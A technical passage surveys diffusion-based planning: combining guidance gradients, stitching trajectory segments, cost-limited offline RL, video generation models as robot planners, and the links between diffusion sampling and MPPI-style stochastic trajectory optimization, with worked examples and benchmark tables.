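A plan often has to meet several requirements at once, such as reaching a goal, staying under a speed limit and saving energy. The usual method is to give each requirement its own guide and add the guides' gradients during sampling. Janner and colleagues describe this as one of Diffuser's advantages.

Adding gradients corresponds to multiplying densities. With guides J₁ to J_K and weights β₁ to β_K, the target distribution is

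p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) exp(β₁J₁(τ)) × … × exp(β_K J_K(τ))

The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the gradient removes the normalizing constant:

∇log p̃(τ) = ∇log p(τ) + β₁∇J₁(τ) + … + β_K∇J_K(τ)

The factors can also be complete diffusion models, such as ones fine-tuned for different objectives. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) describes the product as roughly an intersection, because a plan is probable only if every factor makes it probable. A union averages the densities instead, so a plan can be probable if any one factor makes it probable. Scores alone are not enough to sample from a union, because the sampler must also compare the densities at each point.

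### Two aims that pull apart

Suppose a plan is a single number x with prior N(0,1), and two guides pull it with equal strength toward +2 and −2:

J₁ = −½(x − 2)² and J₂ = −½(x + 2)²

When both weights are 1, the exponents sum to −(3/2)x² − 4, so the steered plans follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/3.

| Steering | Mean | Variance | Chance that x is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 16% |
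| Toward +2 only | 1 | 1/2 | 50% |
| Toward +2 and −2 | 0 | 1/3 | 4% |

Adding both guides makes plans above 1, which are more than halfway to +2, four times rarer than without steering, and the same holds for plans below −1. The samples also lie closer together, which can be mistaken for confidence in a good plan. Larger weights pull the samples even closer to the compromise, since the variance is 1/(1 + 2β) when both weights equal β.

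The conflict would show in the normalizing constant, which is 0.26 for either guide alone but 0.011 for both together. As with an unreachable goal, the sampler never computes this constant. If meeting either aim is enough, a union of the two distributions, each steered by one guide, would be better here because it would put half the plans around +1 and half around −1.

### Noisy plans need a different sum

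The sum of gradients is exact only for clean plans. Suppose each guide is exact for its own objective at every noise level. The sampler then uses

log E[exp(β₁J₁) | τⁱ] + log E[exp(β₂J₂) | τⁱ]

but the correct guide for both objectives is

log E[exp(β₁J₁ + β₂J₂) | τⁱ]

These are equal if the two exponentials are uncorrelated given the noisy plan. The exponentials are generally correlated while the plan is noisy, because many clean plans are still possible, and those that score higher on one objective tend to score higher, or lower, on the other.

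In the example with two opposed aims, the added pull is a third too strong when half of the variance is noise. The correct final variance is 0.33, but with infinitely many noise levels the sampler produces 0.29 if it adds fresh noise at each step and 0.25 if it adds none.

Du and colleagues trace such errors to the sampler and not to the trained models. At each noise level, the summed score does belong to a proper distribution, the product of the separately noised densities. It just isn't the distribution that results from adding noise to the target. As the noise falls to zero, these products still end at the target, so the sampler can follow them by taking extra steps before it moves to the next level. A Langevin step, the simplest kind, is

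τ ← τ + (η²/2) g(τ) + ηε

where g is the summed score at the current noise level, η a small step size and ε fresh Gaussian noise.

On two-dimensional test distributions, Langevin steps raised the average log-likelihood of the samples under the true product from −6.5 to 1.8. Using the same computation for a finer denoising schedule raised it only to −2.9, because that schedule still follows the wrong scores. In another test, a model trained to condition on one object position at a time had to place five objects at specified positions. Ordinary sampling placed all five correctly in 57.4 percent of images. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives the sample momentum, raised this to 62.3 percent. Also accepting or rejecting each move gave the best result, 72.7 percent, but this requires a network that represents the density itself, which doubles memory and computation. The extra sampling steps can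 make sampling five times slower.

### Stacking blocks and mixing gaits

Janner and colleagues combined two guides in a simulation of a robot arm that stacks blocks. They trained one model, Diffuser, on 10,000 demonstrations from a conventional planner and used it for three tasks, where perfect execution would score 100. Diffuser scored 58.7 without a guide at building the tallest possible tower. With guides, it scored 45.6 at stacking blocks in a requested order and 58.9 at rearranging them to match a reference.

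To put block A on block B, a classifier trained on the demonstrations rates whether a state shows A on B, and its gradient steers the end of the plan toward such a state. The other guide is a hand-written formula,

−∑ₜ (cₜ − 1)²

where cₜ is the entry of the state that records contact between the arm and block A. The sum covers roughly the first half of a 128-step plan, so this guide encourages the arm to pick up the right block. The two guides act mainly on different parts of the plan and both help the same stack, so they have little reason to conflict. The scores do not separate their contributions. Two offline reinforcement learning methods, BCQ and CQL, scored zero on both guided tasks.

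Decision Diffuser combines conditions through classifier-free guidance, the method it also uses for target returns. Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, add up the change that each condition yₖ makes to the predicted noise:

ε̂ = ε(τⁱ, ∅) + ω ∑ₖ [ε(τⁱ, yₖ) − ε(τⁱ, ∅)]

Here ∅ is the blank condition, and a single scale ω multiplies the whole sum. Ajay and colleagues assume that the conditions are independent given the clean trajectory. This assumption is not quite enough, because two conditions can be independent given the clean trajectory and still be correlated given the noisy one.

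Decision Diffuser was trained on demonstrations that each satisfied one constraint, such as "block i is higher than block j". At test time, it could put three blocks in a given vertical order, which combines two such constraints.

| Task | Diffuser | Decision Diffuser, one constraint | Decision Diffuser, several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 45.6 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Rearrangement | 58.9 | 62.7 | 67.2 |

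Satisfying several constraints was no harder than satisfying one, given standard errors of about 3. However, the constraints in this test are always compatible, because a tower with i above j above k exists. Ajay and colleagues say the method works as long as the combination is feasible.

Their experiment with a four-legged robot combined skills that cannot occur at the same moment. They trained on 2,500 demonstrations of each gait and then conditioned on bounding and pacing together. According to the paper's table, a separate classifier labelled 60.1 percent of the time steps as bounding and 38.5 percent as pacing, though the paper's text swaps the two figures. The robot switched between the gaits during a run rather than blending them. A product of densities does not explain this useful result well, because no demonstration contained both gaits and the outcome therefore depends on how the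 network extrapolates.

### Joining segments into long plans

Composition can also join skills into a longer plan. *Generative Skill Chaining* (Mishra, Xue and colleagues, 2024) trains a diffusion model for each skill, such as picking up an object, and samples from all of them in parallel so that the skills fit together. This lets a later skill influence an earlier one, for example by requiring a particular grip. Choosing the skills greedily, one after another, would miss this dependence.

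For two overlapping segments y₁ and y₂, the joint density is

p(τ) = p(y₁) p(y₂) / p(overlap)

if the segments are independent given the states they share. The division prevents the shared states from counting twice. Planners usually simplify this by averaging the two noise predictions wherever the segments overlap. CompDiffuser, from *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025), also conditions each segment on its noisy neighbours, so that information travels along the chain in both directions. Two limits remain: errors can accumulate in a long chain, and the right number of segments depends on the task.

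Averaging fails when a segment can reasonably go more than one way. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (Lee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with shared states that should be near either +1 or −1. If one segment settles on +1 and its neighbour on −1, their scores nearly cancel and the shared states end up near 0, which neither segment model would generate. In a maze, that point may be inside a wall. If each segment independently took one of two equally likely options, the probability that all of them matched would be 1/16 for five segments and 1/512 for ten. Denoising links the choices, so the probability actually falls more slowly. Even so, only 15 to 60 percent of CompDiffuser's plans avoided the walls in a giant maze, depending on the start and goal.

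Lee and colleagues address this with two further guides. The reconstruction guide penalizes a version of the restoration gap for the predicted clean plan, without training a separate predictor. The other guide penalizes differences between neighbouring segments' predictions of the states they share. The reconstruction test must use mild noise. With nearly pure noise, the denoiser would return 0, the average of +1 and −1, for any input, so the bad plan at 0 would appear to reconstruct best.

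| Success rate (%) | Skill chaining | CompDiffuser | With both guides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a giant maze | 29 | 69 | 100 |
| Ant robot in a giant maze | 20 | 67 | 89 |
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 5 | 44 | 62 |
| Moving four cubes | 30 | 48 | 55 |

CompDiffuser and the refined method use the same trained segment model, so the gains come from sampling. The reconstruction guide accounts for most of them. On its own, it reached success rates of 95 percent in the point maze and 79 percent in the ant maze. A guided search over candidate plans also improved on CompDiffuser, reaching 74 and 83 percent in the same mazes.

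### Guides that can be switched on and off

*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a driving planner with four optional guides, which penalize deviation from a target speed, motion beyond comfort limits, closeness to other vehicles and distance outside the drivable area. All four are differentiable formulas, so none needs training. The sampler evaluates them on the one-step estimate of the clean plan, so each guide is inexact even before the sampler adds them together.

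In one example, a vehicle approaches the planned car from behind. With only the collision guide, the car avoids the vehicle by driving off the road. Adding the drivable-area guide keeps the car on the road while it avoids the vehicle. The collision formula does not penalize leaving the road, and the trajectory prior was evidently too weak to prevent it. Using a single guide can therefore worsen behaviour that the designer took for granted. The evidence for combining guides consists of individual cases like this one, and the benchmark results do not compare combinations.

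Formulas like these require a plan that contains the relevant future states, but many diffusion policies generate only actions. *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) therefore adds a separate dynamics model and steers the policy's denoising with that model's gradients. Because the policy does not change, the method works with existing pretrained policies and can steer toward several objectives. In simulated tasks with movable objects such as doors and drawers, it reached the desired behaviour 70 percent of the time on average. With low-quality objectives, it did 5.4 times as well as a goal-conditioned policy. However, the steering again relies on a separate dynamics model, so it can favour actions that score well only because the model's predictions are wrong.

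### Separating cost limits from reward

Some requirements are limits, and exceeding them is not acceptable in exchange for more reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, express this in the target distribution

p*(τ | l) ∝ p(τ) 1[C(τ) ≤ l] exp(λR(τ))

where R is the return, C the total cost and l the limit. The indicator 1[…] is 1 for plans within the limit and 0 for all others. It has no useful gradient on clean plans. On noisy plans, the probability of staying within the limit does vary smoothly, and a cost classifier could in principle supply its gradient. Chen and colleagues found, however, that such classifiers' predictions correlated only weakly with true cost. They therefore give the diffusion model the limit as an input and keep the gradient for reward:

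guided score = (1 + w) s(τⁱ, l) − w s(τⁱ, ∅) + λ∇R(τⁱ)

Here s is the model's score, w sets the strength of the cost condition, and λ is the reward weight. The limit can change during an episode without retraining the model.

The reward gradient can still override the cost condition. A small step η∇R changes the cost by about η∇R · ∇C, so it raises the cost wherever reward and cost increase together. To counter this, Chen and colleagues subtract a large penalty from the training return of every recorded trajectory that incurs cost in its first few steps, the part the controller would execute before replanning. The reward predictor then learns to predict low returns for trajectories with early costs. Without this relabeling, strong reward guidance pushed costs above the limit.

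The method stayed within the cost limit on 36 of 38 benchmark tasks, compared with 27 for the next best method. Chen and colleagues also tried swapping the roles, using a gradient for cost and classifier-free guidance for reward. The swapped version exceeded the limit on every task they tried. On one driving-style task, its cost was 2.01 times the limit, compared with 0.63 times for the original.

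### Setting the weights

Separate weights suggest that a designer can adjust each objective without affecting the others. For an exact sampler, differentiating the expected value of one guide with respect to another guide's weight gives

∂E[Jⱼ]/∂βₖ = Cov(Jⱼ, Jₖ)

with the covariance taken under the current steered distribution. The weights are therefore independent only where the objectives are uncorrelated among the plans that the sampler currently produces. In the example with two opposed aims, a small increase of δ in β₁ raises E[J₁] by 1.39δ and lowers E[J₂] by 1.28δ. The covariance itself also changes with the weights, so a setting that is harmless in one combination may not be in another.

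Chen and colleagues' method separates the two roles as cleanly as any planner here, but its weights still interact. They tested four values of each weight on simulated driving. The table shows the combinations of the lowest and highest values, with costs relative to the limit.

| Cost conditioning | Lowest reward weight | Highest reward weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest (w = 1) | Reward 0.39, cost 0.14 | Reward 0.51, cost 1.84 |
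| Strongest (w = 8) | Reward 0.41, cost 0.11 | Reward 0.31, cost 0.21 |

With weak cost conditioning, raising the reward weight increased reward but broke the limit. With strong conditioning, raising it lowered reward, the opposite of its intended effect. Fifteen of the sixteen settings stayed within the limit, so safety was robust to the choice of weights.

The weights on several guides generally have to be tuned together, except perhaps when the objectives concern unrelated parts of a plan and the trajectory prior does not link those parts. The number of combinations to try grows quickly with the number of guides. Testing four values for each of the four driving guides would take 256 combinations, and adding a fifth guide would raise this to 1,024.

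## Video models used as planners

Most of the planners so far work with compact states such as joint angles and positions, which ties each model to one kind of robot. A video model can plan in images instead. It takes the current camera image and either an instruction or a picture of the goal, then generates the frames that should follow if the robot does the task. A second step works out which actions would make the real scene follow the video. Because the generator only produces frames, it can also learn from video without action labels, including internet clips that contain no robots.

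### UniPi

Du, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*, built an early planner of this kind, UniPi. Its generator samples future frames x₁ to x_H from

ρ(x₁, …, x_H | x₀, c)

where x₀ is the current image and c the instruction. It first produces a few frames spread across the whole task and then fills in the frames between them. A small inverse dynamics model then infers the actions from the frames. This second model can train separately, on a smaller set of recordings that do include actions. In the experiments the controller executed all the actions without replanning.

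Du and colleagues first tried Diffuser's method of overwriting the start during sampling, but later frames drifted from the observed image. To avoid this error, they trained the generator with the observed image as an input. On simulated block-placing tasks, this input raised the success rate from 13.2 to 52.4 percent. Attaching the image to every noisy frame and generating from coarse to fine raised it further, to 59.1 percent.

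The training set for these tasks contained 200,000 videos of a scripted controller. On instructions that were not in the training set, UniPi placed blocks correctly 60.1 percent of the time and arranged them in a requested relation 46.1 percent of the time. A diffusion model that generated actions directly from the image succeeded 12.5 and 9.6 percent of the time, respectively.

The evidence from real scenes is weaker. Du and colleagues pretrained the generator on 14 million captioned videos and a larger set of captioned images, then fine-tuned it on part of a set of 7,200 robot clips. A classifier applied only to the last frame labeled 77.1 percent of the generated videos successful, compared with 72.6 percent without pretraining. No robot carried out the actions in these videos, and a video in which an object jumps into place could pass this test.

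### Video language planning

A single generated video is too short for a task such as sorting a table of blocks. *Video Language Planning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds long plans from short clips by tree search. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, proposes next steps, and a video model generates several clips of each step. The vision-language model then estimates from the last frame of each clip how many steps remain to the goal, and the search prioritizes clips with fewer steps left.

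For the block tasks, the search extends two partial plans in parallel. At each of 16 stages, it considers four text steps for each plan, generates four clips per step and keeps the best of that plan's 16 clips. Every five stages, it replaces the worse plan with a copy of the better one. A complete plan requires 512 clips and takes about 30 minutes.

Du and colleagues inspected 50 generated videos per task and method and counted those that showed the finished task. In simulated scenes, the percentages were:

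| Planner | Move blocks to an area | Group by colour | Make a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long video, as in UniPi | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Text steps and clips, no critic | 10 | 42 | 8 |
| Full search | 58 | 98 | 66 |

The search also improved with more computation. On the line task with images of the real table, success rose from 4 percent with a single clip per stage to 56 percent with the full settings.

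To execute a plan, Du and colleagues used a goal-conditioned policy, a network that receives the real camera image and the next generated frame and outputs an action toward that frame. The policy can correct small deviations because it starts from the real scene. It completed the grouping task in 92 percent of simulated runs, compared with 80 percent for an inverse dynamics model. It succeeded in 64 percent of runs at moving blocks to an area and 16 percent at making a line. The best competing method reached 22, 26 and 4 percent on the three tasks. The 16 percent cannot be compared directly with the 66 percent of line plans that looked complete, because the executed version searched only two clips ahead before acting and then replanned. For physical robots, Du and colleagues showed example runs instead of success rates.

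### Video first, or video and actions together

Planners like these remained a niche for years. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a company post, describes them as still a small subfield in October 2025. Researchers now call them world action models. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models*, a survey from Fudan University, the Shanghai Innovation Institute and the National University of Singapore, define the term formally. A world action model predicts the future observation o′ and the actions a together, given the current observation o and the instruction l:

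p(o′, a | o, l) = p(o′ | o, l) p(a | o, o′, l)

A vision-language-action model, the more established kind of robot policy, outputs only p(a | o, l).

The right-hand side of the equation describes what Wang and colleagues call a cascaded design, in which one network predicts the future and another infers the actions from it, as in UniPi. A joint design trains a shared model to do both. Because the equation is an identity, perfect versions of the two designs would give the same plans, but in practice their errors differ. In a cascade, the action network may train on real frames and then have to infer actions from generated ones, while the video network gets no signal about which details matter for control. In a joint model, according to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), the loss for predicting frames also trains the part that outputs actions. However, *From World Models to World Action Models*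 (2026) points out that a joint model must generate detailed images and precise actions at the same time, and these objectives can conflict.

*Neuro Inspired Robotics* reports that the field has moved to joint designs. Wang and colleagues found no systematic comparison at equal scale and with equal data, so this trend does not show that joint designs work better. *OpenWAM* provides a framework for such comparisons. It starts from one video model, trained further on more than 10,000 hours of robot video, and can generate video first, actions first, both jointly, or each separately.

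Some joint diffusion models can switch between these roles without retraining. *HWAM* (2026) describes Unified World Models, an earlier system that gives video and actions separate noise levels. Given clean video and noisy actions, the model infers the actions that connect the frames, and given clean actions and noisy video, it predicts what the actions will cause. If both begin as noise, it produces a complete plan. If the video stays pure noise throughout, it provides no information, and the model acts as an ordinary policy. *GreenWAM* (2026) trains on a fixed mixture of such modes, 15 percent of which is generating video and robot states jointly. Conditioning on clean video or actions resembles inpainting, except that it fixes a whole stream instead of a few entries, and the network learns each case during training.

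A system called a "world action model" does not necessarily plan. Fast-WAM, which *HWAM* also describes, learns to predict video during training but chooses actions without generating any video. The definition in *World Action Model* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues) includes such systems because it requires only that a predicted future help produce, score or train the actions. A system that meets this definition may therefore produce no video plan that anyone could inspect before the robot moves.

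### Recent systems

*Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control* (2025) keeps video generation and robot control as separate stages. The video model learns from robot demonstrations and internet videos of human activity. Asked to open a door, it generates a video of a human hand turning the handle. A separate procedure then converts the hand's motion into commands for a five-fingered robot hand or a simple gripper. This design lets the planner draw on human video, but the conversion has to account for the differences between the human hand and the robot's.

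DreamZero, NVIDIA's system from *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), generates frames and actions together in short chunks, each conditioned on past video, the robot's state and the instruction. After the robot executes a chunk, the real camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, so errors in the predicted frames don't carry over into the next chunk. According to The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*, DreamZero makes about seven predictions per second, while traditional robot controllers run at about fifty. Each prediction contains several actions, so the gap in actions per second is smaller.

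*Cosmos Policy* (2026) fine-tunes a pretrained NVIDIA video model to output actions and a future state. Without planning, it averaged 67.1 percent success on simulated kitchen tasks after training on 50 demonstrations per task. An earlier video-based policy needed 300 demonstrations per task to reach 66.0 percent. When planning, Cosmos Policy also predicts and evaluates the outcomes of actions.

NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs How World Action Models Reshape Robot Manipulation* reports that the success rate of Cosmos 3, a later model family, rose from 28.1 to 36.8 percent in a robot simulation when training started from a checkpoint already trained on action data from many domains. NVIDIA attributes the gain to the architecture, but the two starting points differed in their earlier training, so the comparison supports the value of that training more than that of the architecture.

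Runway released Praxis-1 with open weights on 30 September 2026. The model predicts actions from camera images, the robot's state and a task. It was pretrained on large-scale video, and users fine-tune it for their own robots. Runway calls the model state of the art, but the product page gives no success rates to support this.

### What plays the part of the guide

In most of these systems, an instruction does the steering. By Bayes' rule, a perfect video model conditioned on an instruction samples from

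p(τ | x₀, c) ∝ p(τ | x₀) p(c | τ, x₀)

where τ is now a video. The factor that reweights the prior is the probability that a video like τ has the caption c, which is not a measure of return. Suppose one in five training videos with the caption "put the cup on the shelf" shows the cup falling off. The model should then generate a falling cup a fifth of the time. It also has no reason to prefer a quick or careful execution unless the caption asks for one. UniPi and video language planning strengthen the instruction with classifier-free guidance, but this makes the video fit the caption more closely and still adds no estimate of return.

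Video language planning ranks futures by the estimated number of steps remaining to the goal, and steers by best-of-N selection instead of a gradient. The middle row of the results above gives a rough measure of what this selection adds, since the planner there had instructions and clips but no critic.

Gradient guidance is possible in principle. Du and colleagues note that UniPi's generator can be combined with a learned image classifier, or required to include a particular image at some point in the plan. They illustrate the second option by choosing which block the robot should move. The success rates above do not depend on either option.

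| System | Order of generation | Source of actions | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPi | Video first | Inverse dynamics model | Instruction |
| Video language planning | Video first | Goal-conditioned policy | Instruction for each clip, critic ranks clips |
| Large Video Planner | Video first | Converted hand motion | Instruction |
| DreamZero | Together | Same model | Instruction |
| Cosmos Policy | Together | Same model | Instruction, with evaluation of outcomes when planning |

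### Convincing videos that physics forbids

A video that looks right can still be an infeasible plan. If a block vanishes from one place and appears in another between two frames, an inverse dynamics model still returns an action for those frames, because it has no output for "impossible". Images also don't show some properties that determine what is feasible, such as an object's mass.

Selection makes such errors more likely to reach the robot. Du and colleagues found that their search exploited clips in which objects teleported to the goal or the last frame hid a misplaced object. Suppose that one clip in a hundred contains such an error and that the critic always scores it highest. A search over 16 clips then picks a faulty one 15 percent of the time, and a plan with 16 stages has a 92 percent chance of including at least one.

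To address this, the researchers discarded any clip that reduced the estimated number of remaining steps by more than 50. They chose the highest threshold at which long plans still looked physically plausible to them. Smaller jumps can pass this filter, and the researchers still occasionally saw objects appear and disappear, though they did not report how often.

*Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (Fan, Chi and colleagues, 2026) measured whether generated videos lead to successful actions. Eight video models received a starting image and an instruction for each of nine manipulation tasks. An inverse dynamics model trained on real robot recordings turned the videos into actions, which a real robot executed. The table also lists two scores out of 100 for each model. The first is the overall benchmark score, which combines video quality, instruction following,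 physics and planning. The second is a score for physical common sense from a separate judging model.

| Video model | Physical common sense | Overall score | Real-robot success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | 75.0 | 41.2 | 0 |
| Kling | 71.7 | 37.9 | 9.9 |
| CogVideoX | 70.5 | 40.1 | 0 |
| Hailuo | 57.6 | 52.6 | 2.5 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 48.8 | 44.4 | 8.6 |
| WoW-cosmos2 | 48.2 | 50.7 | 18.5 |
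| WoW-wan | 48.0 | 47.7 | 40.7 |
| Cosmos-Predict1 | 30.2 | 41.9 | 0 |

Hailuo's videos were among those that human viewers most often took for real, but they led to success in only 2.5 percent of trials. Wan2.1 had the highest score for physical common sense, but its videos never led to success. Fan and colleagues write that success on the robot correlates with their benchmark scores, but across these eight models the correlation with the overall score is only about 0.37.

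Not all of the failures violate physics. Several general video models moved the camera or added human arms, and in one example Kling's video stayed still instead of showing the task. The inverse dynamics model can also infer the wrong actions from a good video. In a company post, the robot maker 1X separates three sources of error: the wrong camera viewpoint, motions that the robot's joints cannot make, and impossible events such as teleportation. The success rates in the table combine all three.

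The two WoW models had an advantage because they had been trained on robot data. They come from *WoW* (Chi, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a project that shares several authors with the benchmark and also supplied the inverse dynamics model. The test was also small, since all the percentages are multiples of 1/81, which suggests nine trials per task. If so, the 95 percent interval for the best model runs from about 31 to 52 percent. The test is good evidence that realistic video is not enough for control, but weaker evidence about which video model is best.

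Video models also have difficulty with long tasks. Fan and colleagues gave models 25 instructions with several steps and compared the sequence of actions in each video with a reference plan. The best model scored 17.3 out of 100. More detailed prompts improved most of the other scores but hardly changed this one.

Some newer systems compare the generated video with what actually happens. *NovaPlan* (2026) tests proposed steps by generating clips of them, converts only accepted clips into robot motion, and plans a recovery when execution fails. *Cosmos Policy* reports that fine-tuning on recordings of the policy's own runs made its predictions more accurate and its planning more effective. Such recordings can show the model what happens when an attempt fails, which successful demonstrations rarely do.

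## Comparison with classical stochastic trajectory optimization

Robot controllers planned by random sampling long before trajectory diffusion models existed. In stochastic trajectory optimization, a controller draws many action sequences, simulates each one with a model of the dynamics, and uses the resulting costs to choose its actions. The cost C is the negative of the return J. The mathematics is close to that of diffusion guidance, and two systems from 2024 use diffusion's denoising schedule without a learned prior.

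### Random shooting, the cross-entropy method and MPPI

In random shooting, the controller draws N action sequences from a fixed distribution and executes the first action of the best-scoring sequence. This is best-of-N selection with random actions in place of generated plans. Random shooting works badly for long sequences. If each of 20 actions has to fall in the better half of its range, only about one random sequence in a million qualifies.

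The cross-entropy method samples in rounds. After each round it keeps the lowest-cost sequences, perhaps a tenth of them, and fits a Gaussian with their mean and variance. The next round draws from that Gaussian, so the samples gradually gather in a low-cost region. Which sequences are kept depends only on how they rank by cost, not on how much their costs differ.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) uses the differences too. It keeps one current action sequence U and adds Gaussian perturbations εₖ with covariance Σ. It then weights each perturbation by the cost of the perturbed sequence and moves U by the weighted average:

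U ← U + ∑ₖ wₖεₖ, where wₖ = exp(−C(U + εₖ)/λ) / ∑ⱼ exp(−C(U + εⱼ)/λ)

The temperature λ sets how strongly low costs dominate. Suppose three samples have costs 1, 2 and 4 and change the first action by the amounts shown:

| Cost | Change to first action | Weight at λ = 1 | Weight at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 4 | +1.0 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The λ = 1 weights sum to 1.01 because of rounding. The first action moves by 0.34 at λ = 1 and by 0.50 at λ = 0.2, where MPPI nearly copies the lowest-cost sample. At very high λ, the weights are almost equal, so the perturbations mostly cancel. Averaging can also fail when samples of equal cost pass an obstacle on opposite sides.

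### The MPPI step as denoising

The MPPI step estimates a gradient, although it never differentiates the cost. Define a smoothed objective

L(U) = log E[exp(−C(U + ε)/λ)], with ε ~ N(0, Σ)

The perturbed sequence V = U + ε has a Gaussian density centred on U. Differentiating that density with respect to U multiplies it by Σ⁻¹(V − U), which is Σ⁻¹ε. The gradient of the logarithm is therefore

Σ∇L(U) = E[ε exp(−C(U + ε)/λ)] / E[exp(−C(U + ε)/λ)]

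Replacing both expectations with sums over samples gives exactly the MPPI step, which does not need the gradient of the cost. This makes MPPI useful for legged robots, whose costs can jump when a foot touches the ground, making the gradient unreliable.

The same formula describes denoising. If we treat exp(−C/λ) as an unnormalized density over action sequences and add noise with covariance Σ, the log density of the noisy sequences is L plus a constant, so ∇L is their score. By Tweedie's formula, the MPPI step then moves U to the expected clean sequence given U. This corresponds to the tilted distribution with β = 1/λ and a uniform prior over action sequences. With enough samples, MPPI computes the exact guide, which Diffuser's return predictor only approximates. With few samples and a low λ, a single sample can carry almost all the weight, as in the table.

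*Unifying Model Predictive Path Integral Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Diffusion Models* (Li and Chen, 2025) concludes that diffusion sampling follows the same update rule as MPPI. However, the two differ in step size and noise. When the variance of plain additive noise falls from σᵢ² to σᵢ₋₁², a diffusion sampler moves only a fraction 1 − σᵢ₋₁²/σᵢ² of the way to the denoised estimate and then adds fresh noise. MPPI moves all the way to the estimate, adds no noise to the plan it keeps, and normally repeats the update at a fixed noise level.

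A fixed noise level is a compromise between accuracy and exploration. Suppose a plan is a single number x, the distance a car keeps from a kerb. The cost is x when x is at least 0 and infinite when x is below 0, where the car hits the kerb, so the best plan is x = 0. At λ = 1 and with many samples, MPPI settles at about 0.70 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and at about 0.18 if it is 0.1. Smaller noise brings the plan closer to the optimum here, but when the cost has several local minima, it can leave the plan stuck in a poor one.

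### Model-Based Diffusion

Diffusion avoids this compromise by starting with a lot of noise and reducing it in stages. *Model-Based Diffusion for Trajectory Optimization* (Pan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to planning with a known simulator and no training data. Its target distribution gives zero weight to trajectories that break the dynamics or the constraints and weights the rest by exp(−C/λ).

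At each noise level i, the planner draws a batch of action sequences around the current plan and runs them through the simulator, which makes every trajectory in the batch feasible. It then averages the action sequences, using the same exponential weights as MPPI and a weight of zero for any that violate a constraint. Substituting this average Ū into the score formula and the update cancels the current noisy plan, leaving

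Uⁱ⁻¹ = cᵢ₋₁Ū

where cᵢ₋₁ is the fraction of the clean plan that survives at the next level. Apart from this rescaling, Model-Based Diffusion is therefore a series of MPPI updates in which the spread of the samples, σᵢ/cᵢ, shrinks from one level to the next. Pan and colleagues note that with a single level the method reduces to the cross-entropy method, though its exponential weights are those of MPPI. The update adds no fresh noise, so this is an optimizer that seeks a highly probable plan, not a sampler that reproduces the whole distribution. *DFLAT* (2026), a follow-up for long-horizon problems, keeps the same cost-based target and update.

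Pan and colleagues tested seven simulated tasks and reported the average reward per step. Four of them were:

| Task | Cross-entropy method | MPPI | Reinforcement learning | Model-Based Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.59 | 2.31 |
| Walker2d | 1.06 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 2.63 |
| Humanoid running | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.80 | 2.92 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.25 | −0.13 | −0.63 | 0.67 |

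Model-Based Diffusion had the highest average on all seven tasks. The three planners used the same number of iterations and samples, so the noise schedule is the likely reason for the gap. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less direct. Training a policy for Hopper took almost 18 minutes and planning took 26.5 seconds, but the policy can react to disturbances and be reused in later episodes, while planning produces one action sequence that the controller replays without feedback.

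Even with a known simulator, the method had trouble with a car in a U-shaped maze, where random action sequences rarely reach the goal. Pan and colleagues then gave the sampler a path to refine, which they found with a conventional search that used simplified dynamics. The car could not have followed this path exactly, but with its help the planner reached the goal.

Another weakness comes from generating only actions and computing the states with a simulator. Such a planner can discard a trajectory that hits an obstacle, but it cannot directly move the state that collides. *PAD-TRO* (Chen and Paternain, 2025) generates the states instead and projects them toward sequences that the dynamics allow. The paper reports about four times the success rate of a recent baseline for a quadrotor flying among dense obstacles. It also reports no dynamics error, but a simulator rollout already guarantees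 that, so the success rate is the more informative result.

### DIAL-MPC

A planner that takes half a minute is too slow to control a walking robot. *Full-Order Sampling-Based MPC for Torque-Level Locomotion Control via Diffusion-Style Annealing* (Xue, Pan et al., 2024) adapts the shrinking noise to receding-horizon control. Its system, DIAL-MPC, plans joint torques for a four-legged robot at 50 Hz, using a full simulation of the robot's body and no training.

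After the robot executes an action, the planner shifts the remaining actions forward by one place and adds a new one at the end. If the plan has 20 actions and receives two updates per time step, each action goes through 40 updates before the robot executes it. DIAL-MPC reduces the noise from one update to the next within a time step. It also adds less noise to actions near the front of the plan, which have already had many updates, and keeps a wide search range for distant ones.

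| Method | Walking error | Jumping reward | Climbing success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI, large noise | 0.190 | 0.440 | 0.3 |
| MPPI, small noise | 0.230 | 0.450 | 0.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.119 | 0.855 | 0.6 |
| DIAL-MPC | 0.024 | 0.885 | 0.9 |

In the climbing task, the robot had to get onto a crate more than twice its own height. Xue and colleagues gave MPPI and DIAL-MPC the same number of samples and updates, so the comparison is good evidence that changing the noise level helps. Other parts of the sampling also matter. *LP-MPPI* (2025) reports that removing high frequencies from DIAL-MPC's noise, which makes the sampled controls smoother, improved its performance by 24 and 41 percent on two simulated four-legged robots.

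### Simulators, priors and the cost of a plan

Despite the shared mathematics, these planners and Diffuser depend on different kinds of knowledge.

| | MPPI, Model-Based Diffusion, DIAL-MPC | Diffuser |
|---|---|---|
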